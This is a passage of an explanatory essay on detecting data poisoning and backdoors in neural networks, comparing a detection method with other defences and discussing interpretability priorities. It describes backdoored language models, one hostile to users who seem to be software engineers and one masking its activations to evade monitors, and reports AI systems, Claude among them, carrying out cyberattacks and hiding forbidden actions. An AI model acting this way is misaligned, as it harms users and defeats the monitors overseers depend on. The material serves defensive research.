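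They compared it with seven other defences on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Their rating is 1 if a defence stops every attack without lowering clean accuracy, and 0.5 if it changes nothing. The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59, so both did only a little better than no defence. Even 0.1% of a 50,000-image dataset is 50 images. The ratings are also somewhat optimistic, because they used the threshold that gave each detector its best result.

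In language models, the method was most useful against backdoors that are hard to see in the activations. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activations reached at most 0.76. Another model had learned to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. There, the method had an AUC of 1.00, and the other detectors had AUCs between 0.37 and 0.91. An attacker can therefore undermine the first premise by hiding the backdoor from tools that examine activations.

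Functional attribution works without training data, so it can't assign damage to a training sample. It can help an investigator choose which answers to trace. If the training data later becomes available, the same calculation could compare a flagged answer with each training sample. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, which can distort the covariance. But correlation ignores how large the changes in loss are, so it would help find poisoning samples but wouldn't show how much each one contributed.

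The method also takes more computation than checking activations, and someone has to supply samples that the model handles correctly for normal reasons. Keenan and colleagues recommend using it alongside monitors that take less computation.

### What Anthropic uses its tools for

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why.

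These investigations address a narrower question than Qiu's. According to Lindsey, they often concern what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation drove its decision. Such findings are relevant to the first premise because they could show an investigator which internal state to use as an outcome function. Connecting that state to training data would take a separate attribution method or retraining.

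Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Some errors in a monitor are tolerable if other safeguards catch what it misses, but there is no such backup for a claim that one supplier's sample caused a fifth of the harm. Even an accurate description of the model's state during a cyberattack would not show whether that state came from ten training samples or ten thousand.
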